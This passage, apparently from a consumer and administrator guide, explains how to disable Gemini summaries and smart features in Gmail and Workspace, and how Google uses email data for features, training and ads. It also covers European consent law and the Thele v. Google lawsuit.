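Users can turn these off without losing anything else. With Smart Compose, for example, a user can turn off personalisation and still get generic suggestions, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. That choice applies on every device where the account is signed in.

Thread summaries have no switch of their own. Google advises people who don't want them to turn off smart features, and warns that they will lose other tools too. Engadget found no individual switches under the Workspace setting either, so someone who turns that setting off to get Gemini out of Docs also loses automatic calendar events.

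### What can go wrong

#### The icon remains

The most common surprise is that Gemini still seems to be there after it is turned off. When Ellis turned off the Gmail setting, the Gemini icon stayed in the inbox, but sending it a message produced an error. Kenney reported that with the Workspace setting off, icons, prompts and tips may remain, and clicking them brings up a request to turn smart features back on. Kenney added that Gemini does nothing in the background while the setting is off.

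The tests by Ellis and Kenney suggest that Google leaves the Gemini icon in place after disabling its functions. The icon therefore may not mean that opting out has failed, though some people, including one commenter on Proton's guide, reasonably read it that way.

A missing "Ask Gemini" icon doesn't always mean Gemini is off. According to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*, some American subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans may no longer see the icon because Google is building the features into Gmail more directly. Those subscribers can still get summaries. Checking the settings page and then looking at a long thread for a summary is more reliable than looking for the icon.

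#### A summary button remains

The 2025 article *The Gmail app will now create AI summaries* reported that turning off smart features in the phone app stopped automatic summaries but left a button for requesting one. Google has since changed its requirements and extended the feature to free accounts, so the button may behave differently now. The button matters less to people who object to summaries appearing without a request.

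#### Google asks users to change their minds

The same article warned that the Gmail app would "occasionally pester" people to turn smart features back on. Engadget described a message at the top of the inbox saying that mail sorting needs smart features, and Ellis photographed prompts in the app to turn them on.

Some of these messages are useful, since a person whose tabs have vanished may want to know why. But they also make it easy to turn the features back on by accident. According to a help page for staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, users can turn the features on again by clicking the Gemini icon. Someone who clicks it out of curiosity and accepts a prompt without reading it could turn summaries back on.

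#### Settings found on again

A more serious complaint is that settings have gone back on without the user's knowledge. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that one of its staff had opted out of smart features and later found that they had been "opted back in without them knowing", according to Tom's Guide's *The internet is saying AI is training off your Gmail account*. The article also says that Google responded to the wider controversy by pointing out that users can turn the features on or off.

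Others have told similar stories. The TidBITS participant found the Workspace setting on in several personal accounts but was "certain" of having disabled it in all of them. In November 2025, Brinkmann found smart features on in an account in the European Union, where Google says they are off by default.

Three reports from unconnected people deserve some weight, but they don't show that Google changed the settings. The Verge employee and the TidBITS participant were relying on memory, and the controls are easy to confuse. Someone who remembers turning off "smart features" may have unticked the Gmail setting but never opened the separate menu with the Workspace setting. Others may have changed one account and later checked another, or accepted a prompt by accident. Google also split the older control into two settings in January 2025. If it failed to carry a user's old choice over to both,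 one could have come on without the user doing anything.

An error on Google's side is therefore still possible. A user who wants proof of one can take dated screenshots of both menus after opting out. It's also sensible to recheck the settings every few months, especially after Google announces new Gmail features.

### Is the bundling fair?

People were complaining about the controls well before the January 2026 launch. When Google began including Gemini in its business plans, 404 Media's *Opting Out of Gmail's Gemini AI Summaries Is a Mess* described staff as "already furious" at being opted in automatically and reported that opting out wasn't straightforward. Later criticism is more about bundling, where turning off one feature also turns off others controlled by the same setting.

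Engadget objected that people who turn everything off lose useful tools, including mail sorting, which Gmail had for years before Gemini. Whatever Google's reasons, Engadget wrote, this "actively discourages users from disabling Gemini integration". The criticism is fair, because someone who organises their mail with tabs has a good reason to leave the Gmail setting on even if they dislike Gemini. It is less persuasive for people who learn that they can turn off the Workspace setting and leave the Gmail one on, as Engadget recommends. But they have to find that out from a guide or work it out from Google's help pages, and they still lose automatic calendar events.

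Hawkins wanted Gemini to make tables in Google Sheets but not to read email, and complained that the choice was "all or nothing". That was understandable in June 2026, because Google's instructions from that spring gave the Workspace setting as the way to stop summaries, and turning it off does remove Gemini from the other apps. But the choice was not quite all or nothing. Google's later instructions and Ellis's test show that turning off the Gmail setting also stops the summaries, and Google says this leaves Gemini in Docs and Sheets alone. Hawkins could have done that, but would also have lost the inbox tabs, Smart Compose and parcel tracking.

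Announcing the 2025 split for Google, Kim said that it gave users "even more granular control over their data" and made the settings easier to understand. Three settings do allow more combinations than two, but the new division is between Google's office apps and its other products. It doesn't help someone who wants Gemini in Docs but not in Gmail, or who wants calendar events without Gemini. The claim about ease is harder to accept because technology journalists have published so many guides to the settings, some of which contradict each other.

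Google put Gmail's tabs, Smart Compose and Smart Reply under one control before Gemini existed, as its *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* shows, so it didn't create the bundle to make Gemini hard to refuse. But it later chose to add Gemini's features to controls that people already had good reasons to leave on.

There is also a sensible argument for organising the settings around data. Sorting newsletters, tracking a parcel and summarising a thread all require software to process the contents of messages. Someone who doesn't want Google to use their mail for any of this can refuse in a few clicks, without having to find every feature. Hawkins agreed in part, conceding that a single switch makes sense because many people will want to disable the AI altogether. However, the three settings are spread over two menus, so even these people don't quite get a single switch.

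The argument doesn't help people who object only to the summaries, because Google offers them a choice about data instead. For smaller features such as Smart Compose and package tracking, Google offers both a single setting for the use of data and a separate switch for each feature. A similar switch for thread summaries would let people remove them and keep everything else.

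## Who decides in a work or school account?

In a work or school account, users can turn off Gemini's features in Gmail whatever default the administrator has set. They can't turn them on if the administrator has blocked Gemini, but Google offers that block only on certain plans. On other plans, administrators can only set smart features to be off by default, and any user can then turn them on.

### The November extension

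For most of 2026, Google added Gemini to work accounts one group of customers at a time. In February, it released inbox questions and personalised drafts only to businesses that signed up for a test programme called Gemini Alpha. In one of Barnes's examples, a user asks for a status email to a manager, and Gemini fills in the dates and budgets. Android Authority reported the wider release of personalised drafts in May.

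On 10 November, Google began giving thread summaries and the basic, non-personalised version of Help me write to every Workspace user aged 18 or over. Both are on by default for anyone who has smart features on. Google allowed up to 15 days for the rollout, so the last accounts should have received them by about 25 November.

In January, Google announced that Gemini in Gmail would come within months to Education Fundamentals, its basic plan for schools and universities.

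### Setting a default

An administrator who sets a default decides only where each user starts. Google gives these steps:

1. Sign in to the Google Admin console, the website for managing an organisation's accounts, as a super administrator (the role with full control).
2. Go to Menu > Account > Account settings > "Smart features for Google Workspace".
3. Choose "Set a default" and select on or off for the relevant options.

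Google warns that "Set a default" does nothing unless the administrator also selects the options. A change can take up to 24 hours to reach users, who can still override it in their own settings.

Setting the default to off can be a clumsy way to get rid of summaries because, depending on the options selected, staff may also start without inbox tabs or automatic calendar events.

### Blocking Gemini

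The block stops Gemini in Gmail and leaves smart features as they are. The steps are in Google's help page *Manage access to Gemini features in Workspace services*. In March 2026, Google still required a super administrator to carry them out. By July, Google required only the "Gemini Settings" privilege, so an organisation can now give the job to someone who doesn't control all its accounts. That person needs to:

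1. Go to Menu > Generative AI > "Gemini for Workspace" in the Admin console.
2. Click "Feature access".
3. Select a department or group, if the block should cover only some people.
4. Click "Edit" next to Gmail, choose "Off" and save.

This is close to the switch that people with personal accounts have been asking for. Google classes inbox tabs and parcel tracking as smart features, not Gemini features, so they should stay on when an administrator blocks Gemini. Gmail also has its own entry in the list, so an organisation can turn Gemini off in email and keep it in Docs and Sheets.

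Google says that when an administrator turns Gemini off in one app, people can still reach that app's contents through Gemini in another. For instance, someone in Gmail can ask about a Drive file even if Gemini is off for Drive. Someone without Gemini in Gmail could therefore probably still ask Gemini in Docs about an email.

### Who can use the block

Google lists the block for only two business plans, Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. Schools and universities need Education Plus or one of two paid add-ons. The cheaper Business plans and Education Fundamentals aren't on the list. In the November notice, Google told administrators that they could disable Gemini in Gmail. It linked to the page with these limits but didn't mention them. A college on Education Fundamentals could therefore receive the summaries but have no access to the block.

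Administrators had the same problem in January 2025, when Google raised Workspace prices and included Gemini in the plans. Schoon (2025) reported in *Most Google Workspace admins can’t disable Gemini without talking to support* that some customers without an Enterprise plan found that Google's support staff could unlock the missing menu for them.

Their frustration is plain in *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU*, a thread on Google's community forum ("SKU" means a plan). An administrator at a branding agency wanted time to test the tools and train staff before everyone had them. Another participant's company had contracts that gave it reason not to use AI widely. Several participants confirmed that support had unlocked the controls, but one pointed out that customers on old plans without support couldn't ask.

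Deborah Edwards-Oñoro, a retired web designer, described the process in Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support*. Edwards-Oñoro had to answer "No" about six times in Google's help chat to reach a person. The menu then appeared in under three minutes. The Gemini icon was gone from Gmail on the phone three hours after Edwards-Oñoro turned Gemini off.

These reports are almost two years old, and Google's instructions don't mention asking support. It's still worth asking before paying for an Enterprise plan just to get the switch.

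Since April 2026, administrators on the Business plans have had another, weaker control. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that lets Gemini search a user's mail, files, calendar and chats for context, with switches for each source. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, users may lose AI Inbox and the ability to ask questions about their inbox if the administrator turns off Gmail as a source. Thread summaries will probably stay, because Gemini can still use whatever the user has open.

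| Administrator's control | What it changes | Can it cover just one department? | Can users reverse it? | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default for smart features | Whether users start with smart features on or off | Google gives no steps for this | Yes | Google lists no limit |
| Gemini block | Whether Gemini works in Gmail at all | Yes | No | Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Plus, two education add-ons |
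| Workspace Intelligence sources | Which apps Gemini may search for context | Yes | No, but they can turn Gemini off for themselves | Most plans, including all Business plans, but not Education Fundamentals |

People on Workspace Individual, a plan for someone working alone, have no Admin console. They also got the November features, and can control them only in their own Gmail settings.

### What the user sees in three cases

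Suppose an employee of an American company opens a thread with 20 replies.

If the administrator has blocked Gemini in Gmail, no summary appears above the messages and Help me write doesn't work. The employee can't bring them back, because they require both the administrator to leave Gemini on and the user to have smart features on. Promotions and newsletters should still go to their usual tabs. If Gemini remains after a day, the administrator may have turned off the wrong setting. The standalone Gemini app has a separate control, which doesn't affect Gmail. A Google reseller in the forum thread confused the two and directed people to the app's control.

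If the administrator has instead turned smart features off by default, the employee again sees no summary, but may also find all their mail in a single list. Summaries need both the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting, and the employee can turn both on in Gmail's settings. Long threads then have summaries again, but only for this employee. The administrator can prevent this only by using a block instead of a default.

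If the administrator hasn't changed anything, the summary appears and Help me write is available in new drafts. An employee who doesn't want them can turn off either setting, but will lose the same other features as in a personal account. At a company based in the UK or another place where smart features are off by default, the employee sees neither tool until they turn the settings on.

An employer can therefore block Gemini in Gmail if its plan allows it, but can't use these controls to make anyone keep it on. Opting out affects only a person's own account. Google says that Gemini can use files and chat messages shared with a user even if the person who shared them doesn't have Workspace Intelligence. So if an employee opts out, Gemini will probably still summarise their emails for colleagues who haven't opted out.

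### Gemini in Docs and Sheets

Employees have less control outside Gmail. Engadget found that the Gmail setting works much the same in work and personal accounts, but that turning off the Workspace setting in a work account "does nothing". Gemini still appears in Docs, Sheets and other apps, and only the administrator can remove it completely. If the company's account has no option to block Gemini, the administrator may have to call Google's support.

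Google, however, says in its instructions for Workspace Intelligence that an individual user can turn off Workspace smart features "to disable all Gemini in Workspace features". Both descriptions could be right if the buttons remain but no longer work, as Kenney found after turning off the same setting. Engadget described what users still see, but didn't report whether Gemini answered when asked. Edwards-Oñoro's experience, described on Lireo, is harder to explain this way. The same opt-out steps worked in a personal account, apart from a leftover icon, but not for Gmail in a paid work account. That was in early 2025, just after Google had rearranged the settings, so it may no longer happen.

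An employee can check whether the Workspace setting works by turning it off, opening a document and asking Gemini to summarise it. If Gemini does so, the setting hasn't worked and the employee will need the administrator's help.

The help page of Lafayette College, in Pennsylvania, is useful to people who mainly want to hide Gemini. After the usual Gmail steps, it gives separate steps for other apps. In Docs, users can open the Gemini menu, choose "Bottom bar preferences" and turn off the bar, which hides it in all their documents. In Sheets, they can open "Preferences" in the same menu and untick four kinds of suggestion. The need for separate steps fits Engadget's finding that the Workspace setting doesn't hide everything.

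### How colleges responded

Lafayette's page leaves the choice to each person. Pacific University's *How to Turn Off AI Features in Your Google Apps* does too, but warns staff and students that turning the features off also removes spelling and grammar suggestions.

Other institutions decided for all their users when Google added Gemini to Docs, Slides and Forms on some education plans in February 2026. The features were on by default unless the administrator had already disabled Gemini for Drive and Docs, according to Devicebase's copy of Google's notice, *Select Gemini in Workspace capabilities now available to Education Plus* (2026).

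The IT department at Middlebury College in Vermont "temporarily" disabled Gemini in Workspace apps from 16 February while the campus discussed what to do (Smith, 2026). The department's policy is to evaluate AI functions before enabling them widely, where it has the control to do so. People could still use the standalone Gemini app and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents. The decision saved people who didn't want Gemini from having to find the settings, but it also took the Workspace tools away from those who wanted them.

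The University of Northern Iowa kept the Gemini features. Five days before the rollout, its *Gemini Soon to be Available in Google Workspace Tools* (2026) explained the new buttons to students and staff and advised them not to share confidential university data with AI tools. That advice works for tools that run only on request, but it's harder to apply to Gmail's thread summaries because a confidential message may already be in the thread when the user opens it.

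### Reactions to the November change

Administrators appear to have published little about the November extension, and most of the public response came from journalists. Sood (2026) welcomed it in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, saying a summary is handy for someone who only wants to know whether a deadline has changed. Ellis had expected to be able to ignore Gemini, then realised that some features run without a request, and called its inclusion by default "particularly intrusive".

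Alamo wrote a practical guide for business owners who would rather decide once for the whole company. It suggests listing the inboxes that handle client money, health information, payroll or legal matters, and deciding whether each one should have AI summaries and drafting. A receptionist who answers questions about appointments may want the tools even if the bookkeeper doesn't. The owner then sets the default that suits most inboxes and changes the rest by hand.

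Alamo's instructions for those exceptions need correcting because they mention only the Gmail setting. That setting is enough to turn summaries off for the bookkeeper, but if both settings are off by company default, the front desk will also have to turn on the Workspace setting.

Alamo also recommends emailing everyone to say which inboxes use the tools and that a person must read every AI draft before sending it. Alamo notes that this email matters as much as the default setting on a plan without the block.

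## What does Google do with the email that Gemini reads?

Google says it uses email to produce Gemini's summaries, drafts and answers, and may also use it to improve Gmail's smart features. It says it doesn't use personal email to train Gemini's underlying models or to choose advertisements, unless the user has opted in to certain other services. The exception for advertisements dates from October 2026. People outside Google can't check most of these claims.

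### Four uses of one email

Suppose a hotel emails someone to confirm a booking, and a few replies follow. Gemini may process the thread to write a summary. Google may use the thread, or the person's reaction to the summary, to improve Gmail's features. It could also use the text for training, which means building or improving the AI model itself, or use the booking to show the person ads for restaurants near the hotel.

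People often object to all four at once as "Google reading my email", but Google makes a different promise about each. These promises appear in its privacy statement of 7 April 2026, its help page on smart features, a privacy help page called *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, and the company-wide *Privacy Policy*.

| Use | What Google says | Where Google says it | What the user can change |
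|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a summary, draft or answer | Gemini processes the mail for that task and doesn't keep it | April statement | Turn off the Gmail setting or the Workspace setting |
| Improving smart features | Google may use mail and activity for this while the features are on | Help page on smart features | Turn off the setting that controls the feature |
| Training Gemini's models | Not on personal email without permission | April statement and help page on privacy | Don't connect Gmail to Google Search or the Gemini app, and don't join Google's test programme |
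| Choosing advertisements | Not unless the user shares the data with a Google service that shows personalised ads | *Privacy Policy* | Disconnect Gmail from Google Search |

On the privacy page, Google also makes two promises specifically about Gemini in Gmail. It doesn't use people's content to train or improve generative AI models, and it doesn't store their prompts or Gemini's output without permission. Google addresses these promises to "users with Google AI plans", but people with free accounts have had summaries since January, so the wording may be out of date. The April statement and the page's general commitments, including the one on training, still cover free users.

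### Improving the features

Google's use of data to improve its features gets less attention than training or advertising, but it applies to everyone who has smart features on. For example, Google says aggregated Gmail data helped it develop Smart Compose, and a user study helped it develop Smart Reply. Google also learns from users' actions, such as accepting a spelling suggestion or reporting spam. It says it anonymizes these records, combines them with other people's, or both.

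Turning off a setting stops Google from using a person's mail to improve the features that setting controls. However, Google warns that "learnings" from earlier use may persist, even if the person also deletes the mail, and it doesn't define the term. A harmless example would be Smart Compose learning from many people's mail that "hearing from you" often follows "looking forward to". That pattern would remain in Smart Compose after one of them opted out. Outsiders can't tell whether everything Google keeps is equally impersonal.

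In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google relies on consent to provide smart features. To improve those features, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require asking first. So when a person in London turns on the Workspace setting to get flights added to Calendar, they also allow Google to use their mail to improve the features, without being asked separately.

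### Do Google's two accounts agree?

In its April statement, Google said that Gemini in Gmail "does not retain your data". On its help page, Google says that it may use data to improve smart features and that what it learned may remain after a user opts out. The two statements are consistent if read narrowly, but the April one omits these details, which a reader would want to know.

The April promise and the help page don't conflict on training, because nothing on the help page permits Google to train Gemini's underlying models on email. On retention, the April promise applies only to Gemini. Gmail, like any email service, stores the message and keeps it after Gemini has finished. Gemini could therefore discard its working copy while Google still used the stored message, or a record that the user minimised the summary, to improve a feature.

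In the April statement, Google also said that Gemini's access is for isolated tasks, such as summarising a long email, "and that's it". But thread summaries are a smart feature, so by Google's own account that isn't quite all. Someone who read only the April statement would reasonably conclude that nothing remains once the summary is written. Another sentence about improvement would have prevented that misunderstanding.

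### The training dispute of November 2025

The biggest public argument about Gmail and AI training came two months before the January launch. It began when the YouTuber Dave Jones posted on X that Gmail users had been "automatically OPTED IN" to let Gmail access their private messages and attachments "to train AI models", and told them to turn off smart features in two places. TechSpot's copy of the post is dated 19 November. PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash* dates it to the 20th, probably because of time zones, and reports 7.9 million views and 147,000 reposts.

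On 20 November, the security company Malwarebytes published the same claim. Its article, as reposted in Makologics' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to train its AI*, introduces the news with "reportedly", so Malwarebytes was passing on a claim rather than presenting its own findings. Other sites then relied on Malwarebytes. Windows Report's *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training* says its writer learned of the change from the Malwarebytes article.

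Google answered on X late on 21 November. The Gmail account wrote, "We have not changed anyone's settings," and added that smart features had existed for years. In the rest of the denial, quoted in BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*, Google said it doesn't use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. PPC Land traced that promise to a document from August 2023, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

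Malwarebytes corrected its article the next day. In *[Correction] Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features* (2025), it said it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". After looking more closely at Google's documentation and other reporting, it no longer believed that Google was training its models on Gmail content or had newly opted people in. The correction is to Malwarebytes' credit, but the company had to rely mostly on what Google says.

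#### Why so many people believed it

Malwarebytes said people noticed old settings for the first time and mistook them for new ones because Google had recently rewritten them and made them more prominent. In the United States the settings were already on by default, so "opted in automatically" was a fair description, even though Google hadn't just changed the default.

A user who turns on smart features agrees to let Google use their "content and activity" to personalise their experience. That permission sounds very broad, and anyone worried about AI could easily mistake it for consent to training. The settings were also split between two menus, so a person who turned off one and later found another still on had some reason to feel tricked.

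The claim was more believable because Google was training on some users' data by default in a separate product with nearly the same name, the Gemini app. According to PPC Land, Google had begun in September 2025 to train its models on a sample of people's chats with the app unless they opted out.

#### What the denial left out

Jones wrote about "AI models" in general, while Google's denial covered only Gemini. Smart Compose is also AI, and Google says that Gmail data helped to develop it. Malwarebytes warned in the first version of its article that Google could analyse emails to improve "AI assistants, like Smart Compose or AI-generated replies". The headline claim about training was a mistake, as far as anyone outside Google can tell, but this warning is close to what Google says on its own help page.

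Google's other denial, that it had changed anyone's settings, is harder to judge because of the scattered reports of smart features coming back on.

### When Google does train on email

Google uses some personal email for training if the user opts in to Personal Intelligence. This feature lets Google Search or the Gemini app draw on a person's Gmail and photos to give more personal answers. Google introduced the Search version as an option on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026).

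On its help page for connecting apps to Search, Google says it trains generative AI on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search produces from relevant emails while answering questions, and not directly on the Gmail inbox. Google adds that if an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email", in which case training on the summary means training on the email itself.

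Human reviewers also see a sample of this material. Google says it first takes steps to reduce personal information and separate the material from the user's account, except when dealing with abuse or harm. It also advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want reviewers to see or Google to use for training. People whose inboxes hold medical letters or a client's contracts have good reason to follow that advice.

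Google Workspace Experiments, a programme for trying unfinished features, is another exception. Google updated the programme's terms for personal accounts in March 2026. The programme collects participants' prompts, any text they highlight, and content that Google selects from their Workspace apps. Google says that human reviewers may read this data and that the company may use it to develop machine learning. It says it first aggregates the content it has selected or replaces identifying details, unless the participant sent that content as feedback. Participants can leave at any time.

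So Jones's claim was wrong about people who only had smart features turned on, but something like it is true of the unknown number of people who have opted in to one of these services.

### Gmail and advertisements

Google promised in June 2017 not to use or scan consumer Gmail for personalised ads, and repeated the promise in 2021, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos", with no exceptions.

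The version that took effect on 16 October adds an exception for people who "choose to make data from these services available" elsewhere in Google, if the product they share it with shows personalised ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes both versions. Android Authority's *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reported the change a week after it took effect. The Hacker News, a security news site, followed with a headline that Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) repeated. That headline is good because it includes the condition that the data has to be "shared with AI Search". Ghedin's headline, that Google had given itself the right to use people's Gmail for ads, omits this condition, though the article explains it.

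#### How an email can influence an ad

In Google's own example, a user asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search uses details from the confirmation email to suggest things to do nearby. Digital Trends, quoted by Slashdot, explains that AI Mode (the part of Search that answers questions conversationally) can show sponsored results alongside its answer. The email affects these ads indirectly, by shaping the answer they are based on.

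Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in and that ads won't be based directly on the inbox. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) compares this statement with Google's help page, where Google says that Search may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from email, and that the "same info may be used to show you ads". Ads may therefore still be based indirectly on email. To a user who sees an ad for a restaurant beside their hotel, it will matter little whether Google used the email or a summary of it.

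Google says that advertisers can't see the inbox and that it doesn't personalise ads using sensitive categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The feature is available only to adults with personal accounts, so the exception doesn't apply to work or school mail.

Google's defence that people choose to connect Gmail is fair for anyone who connects it now and reads the terms, but weaker for those who did so between January and October, when the policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail. These people may now see such ads too, according to a report by The Verge cited by anoni.net. In *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Shah (2026) doubted that most people would have agreed to the new clause "if Google had actually asked". A Google spokesperson had earlier told Fast Company Middle East that the company wasn't using Gmail data for targeted ads "right now",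 which did not rule out a later change.

Some of Google's other pages make the exception easy to miss. Google still says on the privacy page for Gemini in Workspace that it doesn't use people's content for advertising, and the note below that statement about Personal Intelligence mentions model training but not ads. The *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* puts the exception under the heading "Never used for Ads".

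#### How to disconnect Gmail from Search

Personal Intelligence is separate from the Gemini features in Gmail. A person can have thread summaries without connecting Gmail to Search, and turning off the summaries doesn't disconnect it. To disconnect it, Shah gives these steps:

1. On any Google site, click the profile icon and choose "Manage your Google account".
2. Select "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings".
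3. Click "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
4. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", choose "Connected Content Apps".
5. Click "Connected" next to Google Workspace. Do the same for Google Photos if it is connected.

AI Mode then stops using the person's mail in its answers, while Gmail's own summaries continue. Ghedin couldn't find this screen, perhaps because everything in the account was already off. Google was also still updating these settings in early November, according to anoni.net's Chinese version, *Google 隱私權政策裡 Gmail 與相簿資料的廣告例外* (2026).

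Disconnecting doesn't delete what Search has already collected, and Google can still use that data for ads. Shah advises people who mind this to delete the data from their Search Services History, a separate page in the Google account. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the data from that history.

The Gemini app has its own connection to Gmail. Ars Technica called the Gemini settings the easiest place to disconnect apps, but the place to stop the ads is the Search menu. According to Shah, Google doesn't use Gmail data from the Gemini app for ads, and anoni.net notes that Search is the only product listed in the policy as processing the data for ads. The Other-products setting isn't a reliable substitute either, because Google recommends turning it on for more personal Search results but doesn't say that turning it off breaks the connection.

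### What outsiders can't check

Google keeps a public archive of its privacy policy, so anyone can compare versions, which is how people discovered the October change. Users can also check whether a summary disappears when they turn off a setting. But neither method shows what happens on Google's servers.

People outside Google can't confirm that Gemini discards a message after summarising it, find out which emails Google has used to improve a feature, or search Gemini's training data for private mail. Someone who sees a hotel ad also can't easily tell whether it was based on their inbox, their search history or the question they just typed.

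Google says independent auditors check its practices against international standards. It doesn't name the auditors on its privacy page or say whether they examined these promises, and an audit of general data protection might not cover training data.

Google's written promises still have some value because they are public and specific, and a false one could bring lawsuits and fines. That is a good reason to think the company isn't secretly training Gemini on everyone's inbox, and none of the critics in the November dispute produced evidence that it was. It's a weaker reason to rely on the promises for years ahead, since Google has just added an exception to one it first made in 2017.

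## Why is it on by default in some countries and off in others?

Smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else. In Europe, Google relies on users' consent to provide them, and European law doesn't count leaving a default setting on as consent. Google gives no reason for the default in Japan. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, the main challenge to the default is a lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*. A judge dismissed it in July 2026, and the plaintiffs have since filed a new version.

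The default for a personal account depends on where the user lives. Google tells administrators that the default for a work account depends on where the organisation's domain is based, so someone who lives in Paris but works for a company in Chicago may start with the features on.

### The two legal grounds in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. The UK kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. Switzerland has a separate law, but Google cites the same two legal grounds in all three.

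The first is consent, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" agreement that a person gives through a statement or a clear action. Google relies on consent to provide the features under each of the three settings, and users can withdraw it by turning the setting off.

The second ground, legitimate interests, covers improving the features. Article 6 allows a company to use data on this ground if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh that purpose. The company makes this judgement first, but a regulator or court can overrule it. Google names running and improving its services, developing new products, and research as its legitimate purposes.

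Google's examples don't clearly separate the two grounds. It illustrates its legitimate interests with a Gmail summary card created from a flight confirmation, but summary cards are among the features users get by turning on the Gmail setting, for which Google says it relies on consent. The distinction matters to someone who wants the cards but doesn't want Google to use their mail to develop new products. Google has no separate switch for that use, so this person would have to object under Article 21 of the GDPR or give up the cards.

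### Why a pre-ticked box is not consent

The GDPR rules out consent by default. Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the same rule in its *Planet49* judgment of 1 October 2019. Planet49 ran an online prize draw in Germany, and its entry form had a pre-ticked box for consenting to cookies that tracked people's browsing for advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and the court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody could tell whether a person had agreed or had simply not read the text beside it.

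*Planet49* was about cookies, but a Gmail setting that is on by default has the same problem. Google can't tell whether people who leave it on like the features or have never opened the menu. As long as Google relies on consent to provide smart features in Europe, it has to keep them off by default and ask users before turning them on.

### How the choice began

Google announced the first version of the control on 16 November 2020, in a post by the product manager Maalika Manoharan. Users could already turn some individual features on and off. Google said the new control added a clearer choice about the data processing behind them, and that it had designed this choice with user research and regulators' expectations in mind. It wanted people to use the features "because you find value in using them, not because they're simply there". The American default is hard to reconcile with that aim,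 because it leaves the features on for people who have never thought about them.

In Google's *Reminder* (2021), an email sent from its Irish office on 12 January, the Gmail team gave European users until 25 January to make a choice if they wanted to keep the inbox tabs, Smart Compose and travel cards. From that date, the settings would be off by default for anyone based in Europe, according to Google's *Smart features & personalization controls in Gmail, Chat, Meet*. In work accounts whose administrator had set no default, a pop-up in Gmail asked each user to choose, according to Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*.

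Google said the settings would "help support compliance requirements", but didn't name the law. The timing suggests it was the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that generally prohibits intercepting or monitoring messages without the consent of the users concerned. On 21 December 2020, a reform of EU telecoms law extended those rules to web-based email services such as Gmail. The January email mentions an earlier one "two weeks back", which would have gone out around 29 December. This evidence is only circumstantial, but the rule change would explain Google's hurry.

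### Japan

Google mentioned only Europe when it announced the January 2021 change. The undated page for administrators lists both Europe and Japan, so Google probably added Japan later.

The only available explanation comes from a press article excerpted in Briefly's *Google Workspace AI 'smart features' are on by default*. The article attributes the default in all these places to "more robust privacy laws" and seems to cite Google's help page for this, but that page lists the places without giving a reason.

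The explanation is plausible. BIIA's *Japan eyes applying domestic law to GAFA* reported that Japanese law prohibited telecoms carriers from looking at the content of emails without users' consent, and that the communications ministry planned to extend its rules to Google and other American companies. In July 2021, *New Japanese Regulation on Telecomunications Businesses Provided by Foreign Business Operators* (Hibi and Shibata, 2021) described an amended law, already in force, that covered foreign providers. Neither source mentions smart features, so the connection is a guess.

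### Thele v. Google

In the United States, two Google users have challenged the default in court and are asking to represent many others in a proposed class action. They filed their complaint on 11 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Noel Wise has the case, according to Law360's case page, *Thele v. Google LLC* (2025).

The plaintiffs allege that Google used to make Gemini's smart features opt-in, then switched them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October 2025 (National Law Review, *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). In their complaint, they say Google did this "secretly". They acknowledge that users can turn Gemini off, but say users have to dig into Google's privacy settings to do so (Insurance Journal, 2025).

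The main law in the case is the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, a wiretapping law that restricts listening to or recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) listed four more claims in a survey of AI lawsuits. Two rely on laws about stored messages and computer data, one on the right to privacy in California's constitution, and one on "intrusion upon seclusion", the legal term for prying into someone's private affairs.

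#### Did Google switch anything on?

Ten days after the plaintiffs sued, Google denied in the training dispute that it had changed anyone's settings. That denial is also relevant to this case, where it and the complaint could both be partly right. If Google added Gemini to a setting that was already on, no user's setting changed, but Gemini still began to process mail that it hadn't processed before. Google introduced the January 2026 features this way. The court hasn't yet considered whether Google did the same in October 2025.

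#### Google's defence and the ruling

On 21 January 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Gemini accessed their data or that they were harmed (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*).

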